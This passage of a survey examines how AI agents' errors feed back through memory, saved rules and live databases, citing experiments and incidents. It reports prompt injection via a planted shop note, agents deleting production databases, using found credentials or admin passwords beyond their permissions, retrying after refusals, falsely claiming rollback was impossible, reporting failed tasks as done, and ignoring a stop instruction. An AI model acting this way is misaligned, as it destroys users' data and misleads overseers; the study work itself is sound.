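The second method was a majority check, which saved an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. It helped or did no harm when the store began with mostly true records. When the store began with mostly false records, the check rejected true answers and saved false ones, because it compared each answer with those records. In three models tested further, the average share of false records at the end was 73% to 93% without the check and about 99.4% in all three with it. Deployed systems often weigh other signals besides agreement when deciding what to save, and may not fail in this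 way.

The third method gave the agent its own previous answer in place of one retrieved record. The results for mostly false stores were inconclusive because the effect varied so much between models. One model's capture rate rose by 84 percentage points, and another's fell by 30.

The last method labelled each record with its origin. The experimenters predicted that an agent would trust its own earlier answers less if it could recognise them, but this happened in too few models to meet the criterion. In one model the label cut the copy rate from 80% to 22%, but in another it raised the rate from 31% to 58%. In all five models, labels that tracked the truth gave better results than scrambled labels, and scrambled labels gave better results than misleading ones. This pattern broke down in every model when the experimenters added two intermediate levels of accuracy. The results support labelling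 records by whether somebody has verified them, but give little support for labelling them only by who wrote them, because an agent's own answers may be right or wrong.

### Rules that come back

Besides answers and whole past runs, many agents store general rules they write for themselves, such as "search by brand name first". A rule is shorter than the run it came from and easier to reuse, but the agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from that run.

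Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule could return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule in a new task and saves a record of what it did. Later it studies that record, finds the same pattern of behaviour and infers the rule again. They call this error reproduction. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the records made under its influence, or any rules the agent has since derived from them.

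Anti-Persistence, a proposed remedy, keeps past runs and their outcomes but never saves rules. Before each task, a selector chooses whether to pass the records on as they are, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or extract warnings from failures. It scores each option by how well it worked on similar tasks, minus a penalty for extra model calls, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. The agent uses the resulting guidance once, and the system then discards it.

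The comparison used ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (simulated shopping) and ScienceWorld (a text-based science laboratory). Each agent collected experience for ten rounds, then attempted tasks it had not seen before. The table gives the percentage of these unseen tasks completed in each environment, in the order above, averaged over three repetitions.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
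|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 29.3 / 33.3 / 9.4 | 70.4 / 36.0 / 27.2 | 72.7 / 43.3 / 44.2 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 46.7 / 45.3 / 22.8 | 87.3 / 47.3 / 33.9 | 98.0 / 50.0 / 44.5 |
| Rules drawn across tasks (ExpeL) | 7.2 / 38.0 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 47.3 / 32.8 | 96.7 / 38.6 / 51.3 |
| Memory with upkeep (AutoRefine) | 36.3 / 37.3 / 15.3 | 83.7 / 40.7 / 27.8 | 88.0 / 48.0 / 43.3 |
| Past runs only | 41.6 / 45.3 / 20.0 | 84.4 / 50.7 / 43.8 | 96.0 / 48.0 / 51.7 |
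| Rules only | 42.7 / 37.3 / 18.9 | 84.7 / 38.3 / 34.0 | 92.7 / 45.3 / 46.7 |
| Past runs and rules | 33.3 / 35.3 / 7.2 | 81.9 / 47.0 / 36.3 | 95.3 / 51.3 / 56.3 |
| Past runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 54.7 / 46.3 / 30.6 | 96.0 / 54.0 / 52.6 | 97.3 / 53.3 / 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine comparisons and came second in the other two, both with Gemma 4. Reflexion was slightly ahead on ALFWorld, and keeping both runs and rules was ahead on ScienceWorld, where Anti-Persistence varied by more than six points between repetitions. Anti-Persistence also used the fewest model calls on average.

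Two rows of the table give more direct evidence of the harm done by saved rules. In seven of the nine comparisons, an agent that kept past runs and rules did worse than one that kept only the runs. With both, Llama 4 Scout completed 7.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks, fewer than it did with no memory. But a bad rule can cause this by being retrieved repeatedly, even if it is never regenerated. As evidence of reproduction itself, Wang and colleagues report associations between earlier and later rules, which they describe as consistent with their account. They also point out that Anti-Persistence doesn't remove the whole loop, because temporary guidance still affects the runs that the agent saves.

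### Experience that used to be correct

An accurate record can become misleading. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it, in *Experience Rot*. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests". The tool description in the agent's context shows the new name, but the agent writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unknown field and saves a meeting without participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

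The experiment used a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Six models did the same final task under three conditions: after an earlier success on the same version, after an earlier success on the other version, or with no earlier task. When the documentation listed priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was highest, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the same version raised this to 100%, and experience with the other version lowered it to 23%.

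Complete documentation hardly helped the experienced agents, because they rarely read it. Novices succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26–49%. The best of those figures came from cases where the tool description in the context already listed the current fields or values. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write, whether or not their experience was valid. Novices always searched it when nothing else gave the field names.

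These agents followed their experience as closely as Xiong's did, but their records were correct when saved, so a strict check at that point would have accepted them. The problem appeared in conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and grew with the number of earlier tasks.

Telling the agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation worked only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the stored state after the write did work, but it took more than twice as many model calls. Each service had a tool for this that returned plain descriptions, such as "Highest" for a priority, so an agent that looked up its meeting could see that nobody was on the list.

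When Xu and colleagues gave agents a hand-written history of an earlier task that included one checking step, the agents also copied the check along with the call, which removed most of the loss. A record that includes checks may therefore be safer than one that shows only the shortest route to a result. This result also means that studies using tidy, hand-written histories can underestimate the problem.

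### From synthetic stores to deployed ones

Invented facts make errors easy to trace, but a model has no prior knowledge that could contradict the stored records. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, planting a different real capital as the false answer. They first tested each model's prior knowledge by asking the question with an empty store. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models had copied the false answer every time in the experiment with invented facts. With real capitals, they copied it in 71% of the least familiar third of cases and 41% of the most familiar third.

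That difference had a large effect. Two of the models, Granite 4.1 8B and Ministral 8B, ran the full loop with real capitals. Starting with nine false records in ten, they were captured in about 17% of runs. The same two models had been captured in 76% of runs on invented figures. Some of this gap may exist because a planted city is easier to tell apart from the truth than a number with one digit changed. The results on invented figures are therefore probably close to a worst case for well-known facts. They may be more realistic for facts no model learned in training, such as a customer's delivery date or an internal budget figure.

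The paper puts more weight on a threshold that carried over to real facts. When the share of false records, $f$, is small, a draw of eight records contains a falsehood with probability about $8f$. If the agent copies a lone falsehood with probability $\gamma(1/8)$, it writes new falsehoods at a rate of about $8f\,\gamma(1/8)$, which exceeds $f$ only if $\gamma(1/8)$ is above 1/8. In 353 of 360 runs on real facts, comparing the measured copy rate with 1/8 correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall. However, the copy rate was measured in the same run it was used to predict. The runs also started with nine true records, and only about 19 runs were captured, so always predicting a fall would also have been right most of the time.

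The share of captured runs also depends on how a system searches its memory. In practice, programs rarely draw records at random and normally rank them by similarity to the question. Switching from random draws to this ranking lowered the share of captured runs from 53% to 3% when one record in ten was false at the start, and raised it from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were false. The ranking tended to return the same eight records at every step, so a store stayed close to its starting state. It could not favour the true records, because the question does not contain the disputed number. This test covered two models and ten facts.

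Many deployed systems also overwrite or delete records. In those systems, the ceiling of 159/160 no longer applies, and the truth can disappear from the store. Deletion can also remove the error. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how many stores in real use behave like theirs.

The experiments by Xiong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are closer to practice because they use longer tasks and retrieve records by relevance. But their agents worked on benchmarks, where a program can check whether each task succeeded, and both the strict storage rule and the Anti-Persistence selector rely on the result. A deployed agent often has only its own report. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done. A memory store that relied on those reports would have saved nearly every failure as a success to imitate.

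## What changes when the agent can write to databases and other live systems?

When an agent writes to a company's records, people and other programs may act on the entry before the agent looks at it again. The results can then look like independent confirmation of what the agent wrote. Suppose a support agent misreads a complaint and marks an order as lost. Overnight, a stock program writes the item off and the warehouse sends a replacement. The next morning, the agent finds three records suggesting that the first parcel is gone, all caused by its own mistake.

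Suppose the agent starts from even odds that the parcel is lost, and considers each such record nine times as likely if the parcel is lost as if it is not. If it treats the three records as independent, it arrives at odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. The odds should still be even, because the records contain no new information about the parcel. Ortega and colleagues proposed a correction that stops a model from treating its own actions as evidence. Here it removes only one factor of nine, leaving odds of 81 to 1, because other programs wrote the other two records.

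### Retries, old readings and planted text

Even a correct decision can do damage if the agent doesn't learn what its last action did. Suppose it refunds a customer 40 euros, the payment goes through, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent observes a timeout, which is also what it would observe if the payment had failed. It tries again, and the customer gets 80 euros. If each confirmation goes missing with probability $p$ and the agent retries until one arrives, the average number of refunds is

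$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At $p$ = 5% the average is only about 1.05 refunds per customer, but one customer in twenty gets at least two. The duplicate then becomes part of the state, so an agent that checks the accounts the next day finds a customer who owes 40 euros and may send a demand for it. *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026), an article by the database company Cockroach Labs, describes such double writes as a common failure of agents in production.

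An agent can also act on a reading that is out of date. Suppose a customer has 100 credits, and one agent reads the balance to deduct 30. Before it writes the new balance, a second agent reads the same 100, deducts 20 and writes 80. The first agent then writes 70. The balance should be 50, but the second agent's deduction is lost without an error message. Language models may take minutes to decide or rely on old notes, which can make the gap between reading and writing long. One remedy is a conditional write, which here would set the balance to 70 only if it was still 100. The write would fail, and the first agent would have to read the balance again. The data can also change between a rule check and the write that it allowed.

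Outsiders such as customers can also write to the state by filling in forms and sending messages. An agent that later reads this text may follow instructions in it, which is known as prompt injection. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this with a simulated shop. The user asked only for a summary of the five latest support notes, but one of the shop's notes contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first and not to mention it. On the four database systems that use the query language SQL, agents that had read the note carried out the deletion in 35–48% of trials. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the rate may not hold for the largest models.

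An outsider can inject an instruction into text the agent reads without any feedback loop. But a loop can start if the agent follows the instruction and changes data that it reads later. For example, if the agent deletes cancelled orders from a database, its next sales report will show no cancellations.

### Three lost databases

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the live application's database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. The platform's own rollback restored the data, according to a summary that Kaya and colleagues compiled from posts by the founder and Replit's chief executive.

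Outsiders cannot easily establish what the agent observed before the deletion. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) started from the report's explanation that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They built an offline copy in which running the program's tests wiped production rows, and gave the task to current models. The models wiped the rows in about half of the sessions. In a second copy, where the tests used a temporary database, the rows survived in all 15 sessions. Replit's agent may therefore have seen a routine command with no sign that it would touch live data.

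DataTalks.Club offers courses in data engineering. In February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes the plan. He would start with the existing pages, then handle the domain settings, then put a new version on a subdomain, and make the final switch only when everything worked. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against sharing infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, but Grigorev didn't think a second setup was worth the cost and trouble.

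He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a state file listing the ones it manages. The agent was working from an outdated state file. Fortune (2026) traces the confusion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent ran the command to destroy everything on the list, which removed the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support team held internally.

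The third loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a separate test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, says that a single request to Railway's interface deleted the database and all the backups on the volume. The outage lasted 30 hours.

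Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface allowed deletions without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the token gave access to far more than staging. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed the interface to delay deletions.

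One test of whether a loop caused a loss is whether the agent had to read back something it had changed itself. In the accounts of the Replit and PocketOS incidents, it didn't. The PocketOS agent reacted to a failed attempt, but no error grew from one step to the next, and a single request did all the damage. The DataTalks.Club incident comes closest to a loop, because Terraform writes its state file on one run and relies on it on the next. If an earlier run by the agent created the duplicates, its own actions helped set up the mistake, although the deletion itself took only one command.

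The Replit agent's false statement about the rollback could have led to a second loss, because the founder might have believed it and given up on the data, or started rebuilding on top of what was left.

Single wrong actions without an attacker seem to be common among publicly reported failures. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 had no attacker. When they replicated a wider set of incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the blamed cause was absent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, 92 of them safety failures without an attacker. Both collections depend on what people chose to report, so neither shows how often agents fail in general.

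Part of the problem is that the agents lack information about the hazard. In the replications, all five models did less harm when each tool result was followed by a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Most of the harm remained when the note was the same length but didn't mention the hazard. Somebody has to know about the hazard beforehand to write such a warning, and the owners of these three databases evidently didn't.

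### What decides the damage

Kaya and colleagues studied how much data loss depends on the model, on a guard in front of the database, and on the database engine, the program that stores the data. They first used a script instead of a model to apply 22 typical mistakes, where applicable, to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. With default settings and no backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and engine permanently destroyed protected data, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. Every backup in the test was fully up to date, which a real company can't count on.

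In the second half of the study, four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters worked as agents on nine engines, and two more models took part in smaller tests. The tasks contained unannounced hazards, such as a request to clean up test data stored beside production data, or to free disk space quickly. Every fiftieth production row was marked as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a marked row disappeared or changed without the task requiring it, and the engine's own recovery tools couldn't restore it.

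Each engine ran once with its default account, often an administrator's, and once with a restricted account that could normally read and change rows but not delete whole tables. SQLite has no user accounts, so it ran only once. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of about 432 trials that ended in permanent loss. The two columns on the right leave out a spare copy of the orders table that the shop kept next to the original.

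| Engine | Any protected rows, default | Any protected rows, restricted | Original rows only, default | Original rows only, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ClickHouse | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
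| MySQL | 15.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | – | about 6 | – |

Agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of Cassandra's 432 default trials. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and these snapshots restored everything, so its zero doesn't show that the agents were more careful there. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The experimenters attempted recovery within seconds, so an operator who noticed the loss hours later would recover less.

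In more than half of the losses (215 of 392), only the spare copy was gone. Most of these came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the copy was not on the list. The agent did as it was told, so the count partly reflects careless instructions.

The restricted account prevented the loss of original rows where it blocked the operation that caused the loss. On Valkey, nearly all of these losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the account could not run. On PostgreSQL, the loss rate stayed at 4.9% because the account could still delete rows. With the default account, the planted note caused about half of the PostgreSQL losses.

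It is still unclear whether the database engine or the model has more effect on permanent data loss. With default accounts, the loss rate ranged from 0% to 15.5% across engines and from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models. The spread across engines was 1.13 times the spread across models, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.39. The planned comparison instead measured attempted damage, which varied about four times as much between engines as between models, but it also counted deletions that the task had asked for.

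In the scripted half, the researchers also tried a list of forbidden command patterns. The list blocked every mass update, while the restricted account blocked none. But it missed a third of the damaging changes to table structure, all of which the account blocked. Neither guard stopped a clean-up that was meant for staging but ran on production data. These results probably overstate how well the list works, because the same people wrote both the list and the mistakes it was tested on.

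Some agents tried another way after being refused. In the disk space task, when the restricted account couldn't empty or drop a table, the agent deleted rows from it in the next command or soon after in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The experimenters had also left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents with the restricted account found it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, much as the PocketOS agent used the token it found. Eighteen of those 24 trials were in a task that asked for a change the account couldn't make.

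The study tested no frontier models, and its researchers also develop a database tool, which is a possible conflict of interest. Each engine's figures rest on about a dozen independent task templates, so differences between neighbouring rows of the table may well be due to chance. Every trial started with a fresh copy of the shop, so the figures cover damage within one short session and leave out anything that builds up when an agent returns to a database it has already damaged.

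### Loops that nothing stops

When an agent keeps acting, the effects of its errors multiply. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other costly steps without an effective limit. In Bisheng, an open-source project, they found code that calls the model again whenever it requests another web search. Each request lengthens the message history. The model will usually stop requesting searches, but the code doesn't limit how many times this can repeat.

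When the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If something in the conversation causes the empty answers, the extra line may not help.

Common agent frameworks already offer limits, including a maximum number of turns, a cap on retries, a timeout and a spending budget. Such a limit works only if the program enforces it regardless of the model's output and applies it to the whole run, including restarts. Suppose an agent may take at most 10 turns per attempt, and an evaluator restarts it after every rejected result. The agent can then take up to $10k$ turns over $k$ attempts, so the program must also limit $k$.

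Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for paths without such limits and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It reported 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the projects, but the program doesn't run the code, so it can't recognise an agent that repeats itself for reasons not visible there. It also can't measure how often a run has continued indefinitely, only find places where one could. The researchers expect high bills and an overloaded model service in 65 of the 68 cases.

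A turn limit restricts damage only loosely. An agent with 20 turns can send 20 wrong refunds, so an operator may want a separate limit on the number or value of payments. Stopping an agent at its turn limit can also leave work half done. In the main part of the database study, 123 of the 739 trials with damage ended without a report to the user. In 122 of those, the agent had reached its limit of 15 turns.

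### Transactions, checkpoints and rollback

A transaction groups several writes so that the database carries out either all of them or none, which prevents some half-finished work. Cockroach Labs gives the example of an agent that marks a task as complete and then saves the result. If the program crashes between the two writes, the next agent sees the task marked complete and moves on, although no result was saved. If both writes were in one transaction, the crash would undo the first, and the task would still be open.

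The usual remedy for retries is to give each operation an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats it. The database rejects a second record with the same identifier, so the repeat has no effect. If the payment company also checks the identifier, the 40-euro refund would happen only once, no matter how many confirmations went missing.

A transaction protects against interruption but doesn't check whether the data is right, so an agent can still commit a wrong delivery date. Once the transaction is committed, undoing it requires a backup or another recovery tool. Database engines also differ in which operations they can roll back. In scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, PostgreSQL and SQLite could restore a table that a script had dropped inside an open transaction. MySQL and MariaDB commit the transaction before they drop the table, so the rollback had no effect.

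An agent that has gone wrong over many steps needs to return to an earlier point, and its context has to return with it. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint before each decision of the model:

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ the state of the files in the agent's working directory. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint $d_k$ and writes a note on what it has learned. The software then restores both parts and adds the notes $M$ from all abandoned attempts to the old context:

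$$s'_k = s_k, \qquad c'_k = \text{Inject}(c_k, M).$$

The test had 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent, and a run failed if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. The agents used GPT-5.4. Zhuang and colleagues also switched off one part of the method at a time.

| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
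|---|---|
| Nothing, it had to continue from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and context, with notes | 87.8% |
| Context only, with notes | 43.9% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without notes | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but leaving the errors in its files worked worse than restoring nothing, just as cleaning the history made results worse in the planning grid of Pakhomov and colleagues. In the file tasks, restoring the context also returned the agent to an earlier point in its work, so its transcript no longer matched its files. Without notes, it probably repeated mistakes that were no longer in its context.

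One task shows why going back to an intermediate step can work better than starting over. The agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and list a set of files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The repair was the easy part in all the runs described. An agent that couldn't rewind then used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files with valid images, and its later replacements weren't identical to the originals. Another agent restarted after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the repair, and it failed 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, but it went back to the step just before it, kept the repair and finished the task.

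The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests the agent could submit work and learn from an outside program what was wrong. Many deployed agents have no such program and may not notice that they should go back. The experiments also had no limit on steps or cost.

AgentRewind restores only the working directory. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to other running programs, so it can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment. Restoring a shared database to its state at noon also deletes the orders that customers placed after noon. Some changes remain even after a restore. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by mistake was still there after Kaya and colleagues had recovered the data.

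Cockroach Labs points out that restoring only the database also leaves the agent's notes and its place in the task unchanged. The agent may then rely on a success message for a write that no longer exists. In the receipt experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, the combination of a success message and a missing write had the lowest completion rate. An operator who restores a database should therefore also tell the agent which of its actions the restore undid.

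### Several agents on the same state

When agents share a database, one agent's output is another's observation, and a loop can run through both. Take the shop example with a gain of 1.04 and split the work between two agents. A planning agent reads the forecast and sets a sales target whose distance from true demand is 1.3 times as large. The forecasting agent reads the target and gives it a weight of 0.8. One passage round the loop multiplies the error by

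$$g = g_1 g_2 = 1.3 \times 0.8 = 1.04,$$

so it grows exactly as before. A test of the forecasting agent alone would show that it shrinks any error in its input, and nobody would find the problem by reading one agent's transcript.

Agents can also create shared state that their operator didn't plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files during the July attack on the Hugging Face platform. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites the same investigation as an example of agents altering what their tool calls returned.

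### Chasing a score

A feedback loop can do harm even when every observation is accurate. Suppose a support agent is assigned to reduce the number of open complaints, and it keeps notes on what worked. It closes all complaints with no activity for two weeks. The number falls, so the agent next closes those with no activity for one week, and then for three days. Each count is accurate, but it leaves out customers whose complaints were closed before anyone solved their problems.

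If each success leads the agent to close more unsolved complaints in the next round, by a fraction $r$, this side effect grows by a factor of $1+r$ each round. An error with a loop gain of $1+r$ grows the same way, but here the agent has made no error about the score.

The database study contains a single-session version of this. When agents were told that the disk was 95% full and that they should reduce usage at once, they often deleted the spare copy of the orders table or rows of the audit log. Both deletions free space, but disk usage doesn't measure what the shop has lost. The trials were too short to show whether agents would have gone further each time the figure improved.

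The consequences of an agent's mistake depend largely on where its side effects end up. Cockroach Labs mentions autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that edits a training script, runs a short training job and keeps the change if the result improves. A bad change mostly wastes some computing time. In the support example, customers who write again could correct the agent, but only if the score counts their new messages as open complaints.

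## Which loops does an advisory-only system avoid?

A system without write access can't enter a wrong delivery date in a database it will later read, refund a customer twice, or delete a production table. If a customer's note contains a planted instruction to delete orders, the system can at worst pass it on as a recommendation, and the person reading it may question its source.

An advisory-only system still has the feedback loop through its context. The models that lost count in the running-total experiment only answered questions, yet their own earlier answers misled them. The loop through saved notes also remains. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agent only answered questions and a program filed the answers, yet most stores ended up containing mostly false notes. A support assistant that may only recommend has this loop if its software saves past recommendations and retrieves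 them for new cases.

People who follow the advice also change the state, and the system reads the result.

| Path by which an error can return | Advice only | Approval of each action | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text in the context | open | open | open |
| The system's own notes, if it keeps any | open | open | open |
| Records the system changes itself | closed | open if somebody approves the change | open |
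| Records that people change on its advice | open | open | open |

### Instructions and permissions

Withholding a system's permission to act is a more reliable way to make it advisory than telling it not to act, because the restriction holds regardless of what is in the context. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The code freeze at SaaStr was also only an instruction.

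Bernstein's *Opt-in LLM watcher*, the documentation for a program that coordinates coding agents, describes a language model that comments on a run for the engineer on call but cannot act on it. For example, the model might point out that a task has started four times with the same failing test. It receives a read-only copy of each event and has no access to the task list, the files or the program that starts agents. The software never carries out its suggestions automatically. A loop remains through the engineer, because if she restarts a task in response to a suggestion, the model then reads the restart as a new event.

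A system is harder to keep read-only when its tools come from many suppliers. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets an agent discover tools while it runs, but Yan points out that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description cover everything it does. Yan had a language model sort 100 unfamiliar tools by their descriptions. It agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90% of the tools and on the complete set of action types for 69%. The test set was deliberately difficult, and the reviewers also relied only on the descriptions. An operator who allows every tool that seems from its description only to read data may therefore allow one that writes. Removing write permission from the database account prevents this problem for the database but not for the web, where opening certain links confirms an order or cancels a subscription.

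### How carefully people approve

Many systems fall between advice and autonomy. The agent proposes an action, a person approves or refuses it, and the software carries out approved actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approval step as the default before its coding agent runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026 the company began replacing that default with an automated check, and it published data on how people had used the approval prompts.

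Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and the company was making the case for its new default.

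The 113 people in Yan's study did better, but they still let many unwanted actions through. None had a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the unwanted ones. Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to have the system ask them, and about 60% of the unwanted actions went through, nearly all with the participant's approval. Fatigue had little time to build up over 18 actions, so these people may have had trouble telling which actions went too far.

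A prompt can also fail to show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. An agent may also continue after the user refuses a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant had refused several requests, after which the agent continued in a different way. The participant couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

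People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans Anthropic's agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with. Still, an operator who wants real human judgment will probably get more of it from a few prompts about whole plans than from hundreds about single commands.

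### The shop with an adviser

Careful approval would not help with the next kind of loop, because every action in it is reasonable. Suppose the purchasing agent that wrote its forecasts into the sales column no longer has write access. It now reads the sales figures and shows a forecast to a buyer, who decides what to order. True demand is 100 units a week, but the forecast is 80. The buyer stocks 80, the shop sells out, and the tills record 80 sales. The forecast looks perfect, so the next one is 80 too. All the records are accurate, but they don't include the 20 customers a week who leave empty-handed.

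If the adviser simply predicts last week's sales $f_t$, and the buyer stocks a fraction $m$ more than the forecast, the next forecast is

$$f_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; (1+m)\,f_t\big).$$

With $m = 0$, any forecast between 0 and 100 reproduces itself, so a shortfall has a loop gain of exactly 1. A forecast that is too high doesn't last, because if the buyer stocks 120, the shop sells 100 and the next forecast is right. Only forecasts that are too low persist, and nobody can find these errors by comparing forecasts with sales.

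If the buyer instead stocks 10% above the forecast, sales rise to 88, then to 96.8, and in the third week the shop stocks about 106 and sells 100. From then on the forecast is correct and about ten units a week are left over. The shop learns what demand is by carrying this spare stock. It might be cheaper to record when the shelf was empty. From "80 sold, none left on Thursday", the adviser can infer that demand was at least 80.

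When demand varies, even a correct forecast can deteriorate. Suppose demand is 90 in half the weeks and 110 in the others. A buyer who stocks the average, 100, sells 90 in the slow weeks and 100 in the busy ones, an average of 95. If each new forecast is the previous average of sales, the buyer next stocks 95 and average sales fall to 92.5, then to 91.25, and continue towards 90. If the buyer instead adds a 10% margin to the forecast and stocks 110, that covers the busy weeks and the forecast stays at 100.

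### The spiral in airline seats

Airlines have a version of this problem. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers on each flight. Some customers would pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. When the airline releases more cheap tickets, these customers buy them, full-fare sales fall, and the airline concludes that full-fare demand has dropped. It then reserves fewer seats on the next flight, and the cycle repeats.

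Their numerical example has 100 seats, with a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. The airline's model assumes that about 75 cheap-fare customers arrive first, followed by about 75 full-fare customers. In reality, three groups of about 50 arrive in this order: those who only buy cheap tickets, those who will buy either, and those who only buy full-fare tickets. The best policy is to reserve 95 seats for sale at full fare. Based on its model, the airline reserves only 70 and loses some revenue.

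The larger loss comes from updating the model. In ten simulated series of 2,000 flights, the airline began by reserving all 100 seats and adjusted the number after each flight based on full-fare sales. In all ten, the number fell to the worst possible value. Ignoring random variation, revenue per flight is about 98 with 95 seats reserved, 91 with 70, and 70 with none. The airline would have earned more by keeping its faulty model and ignoring the sales data.

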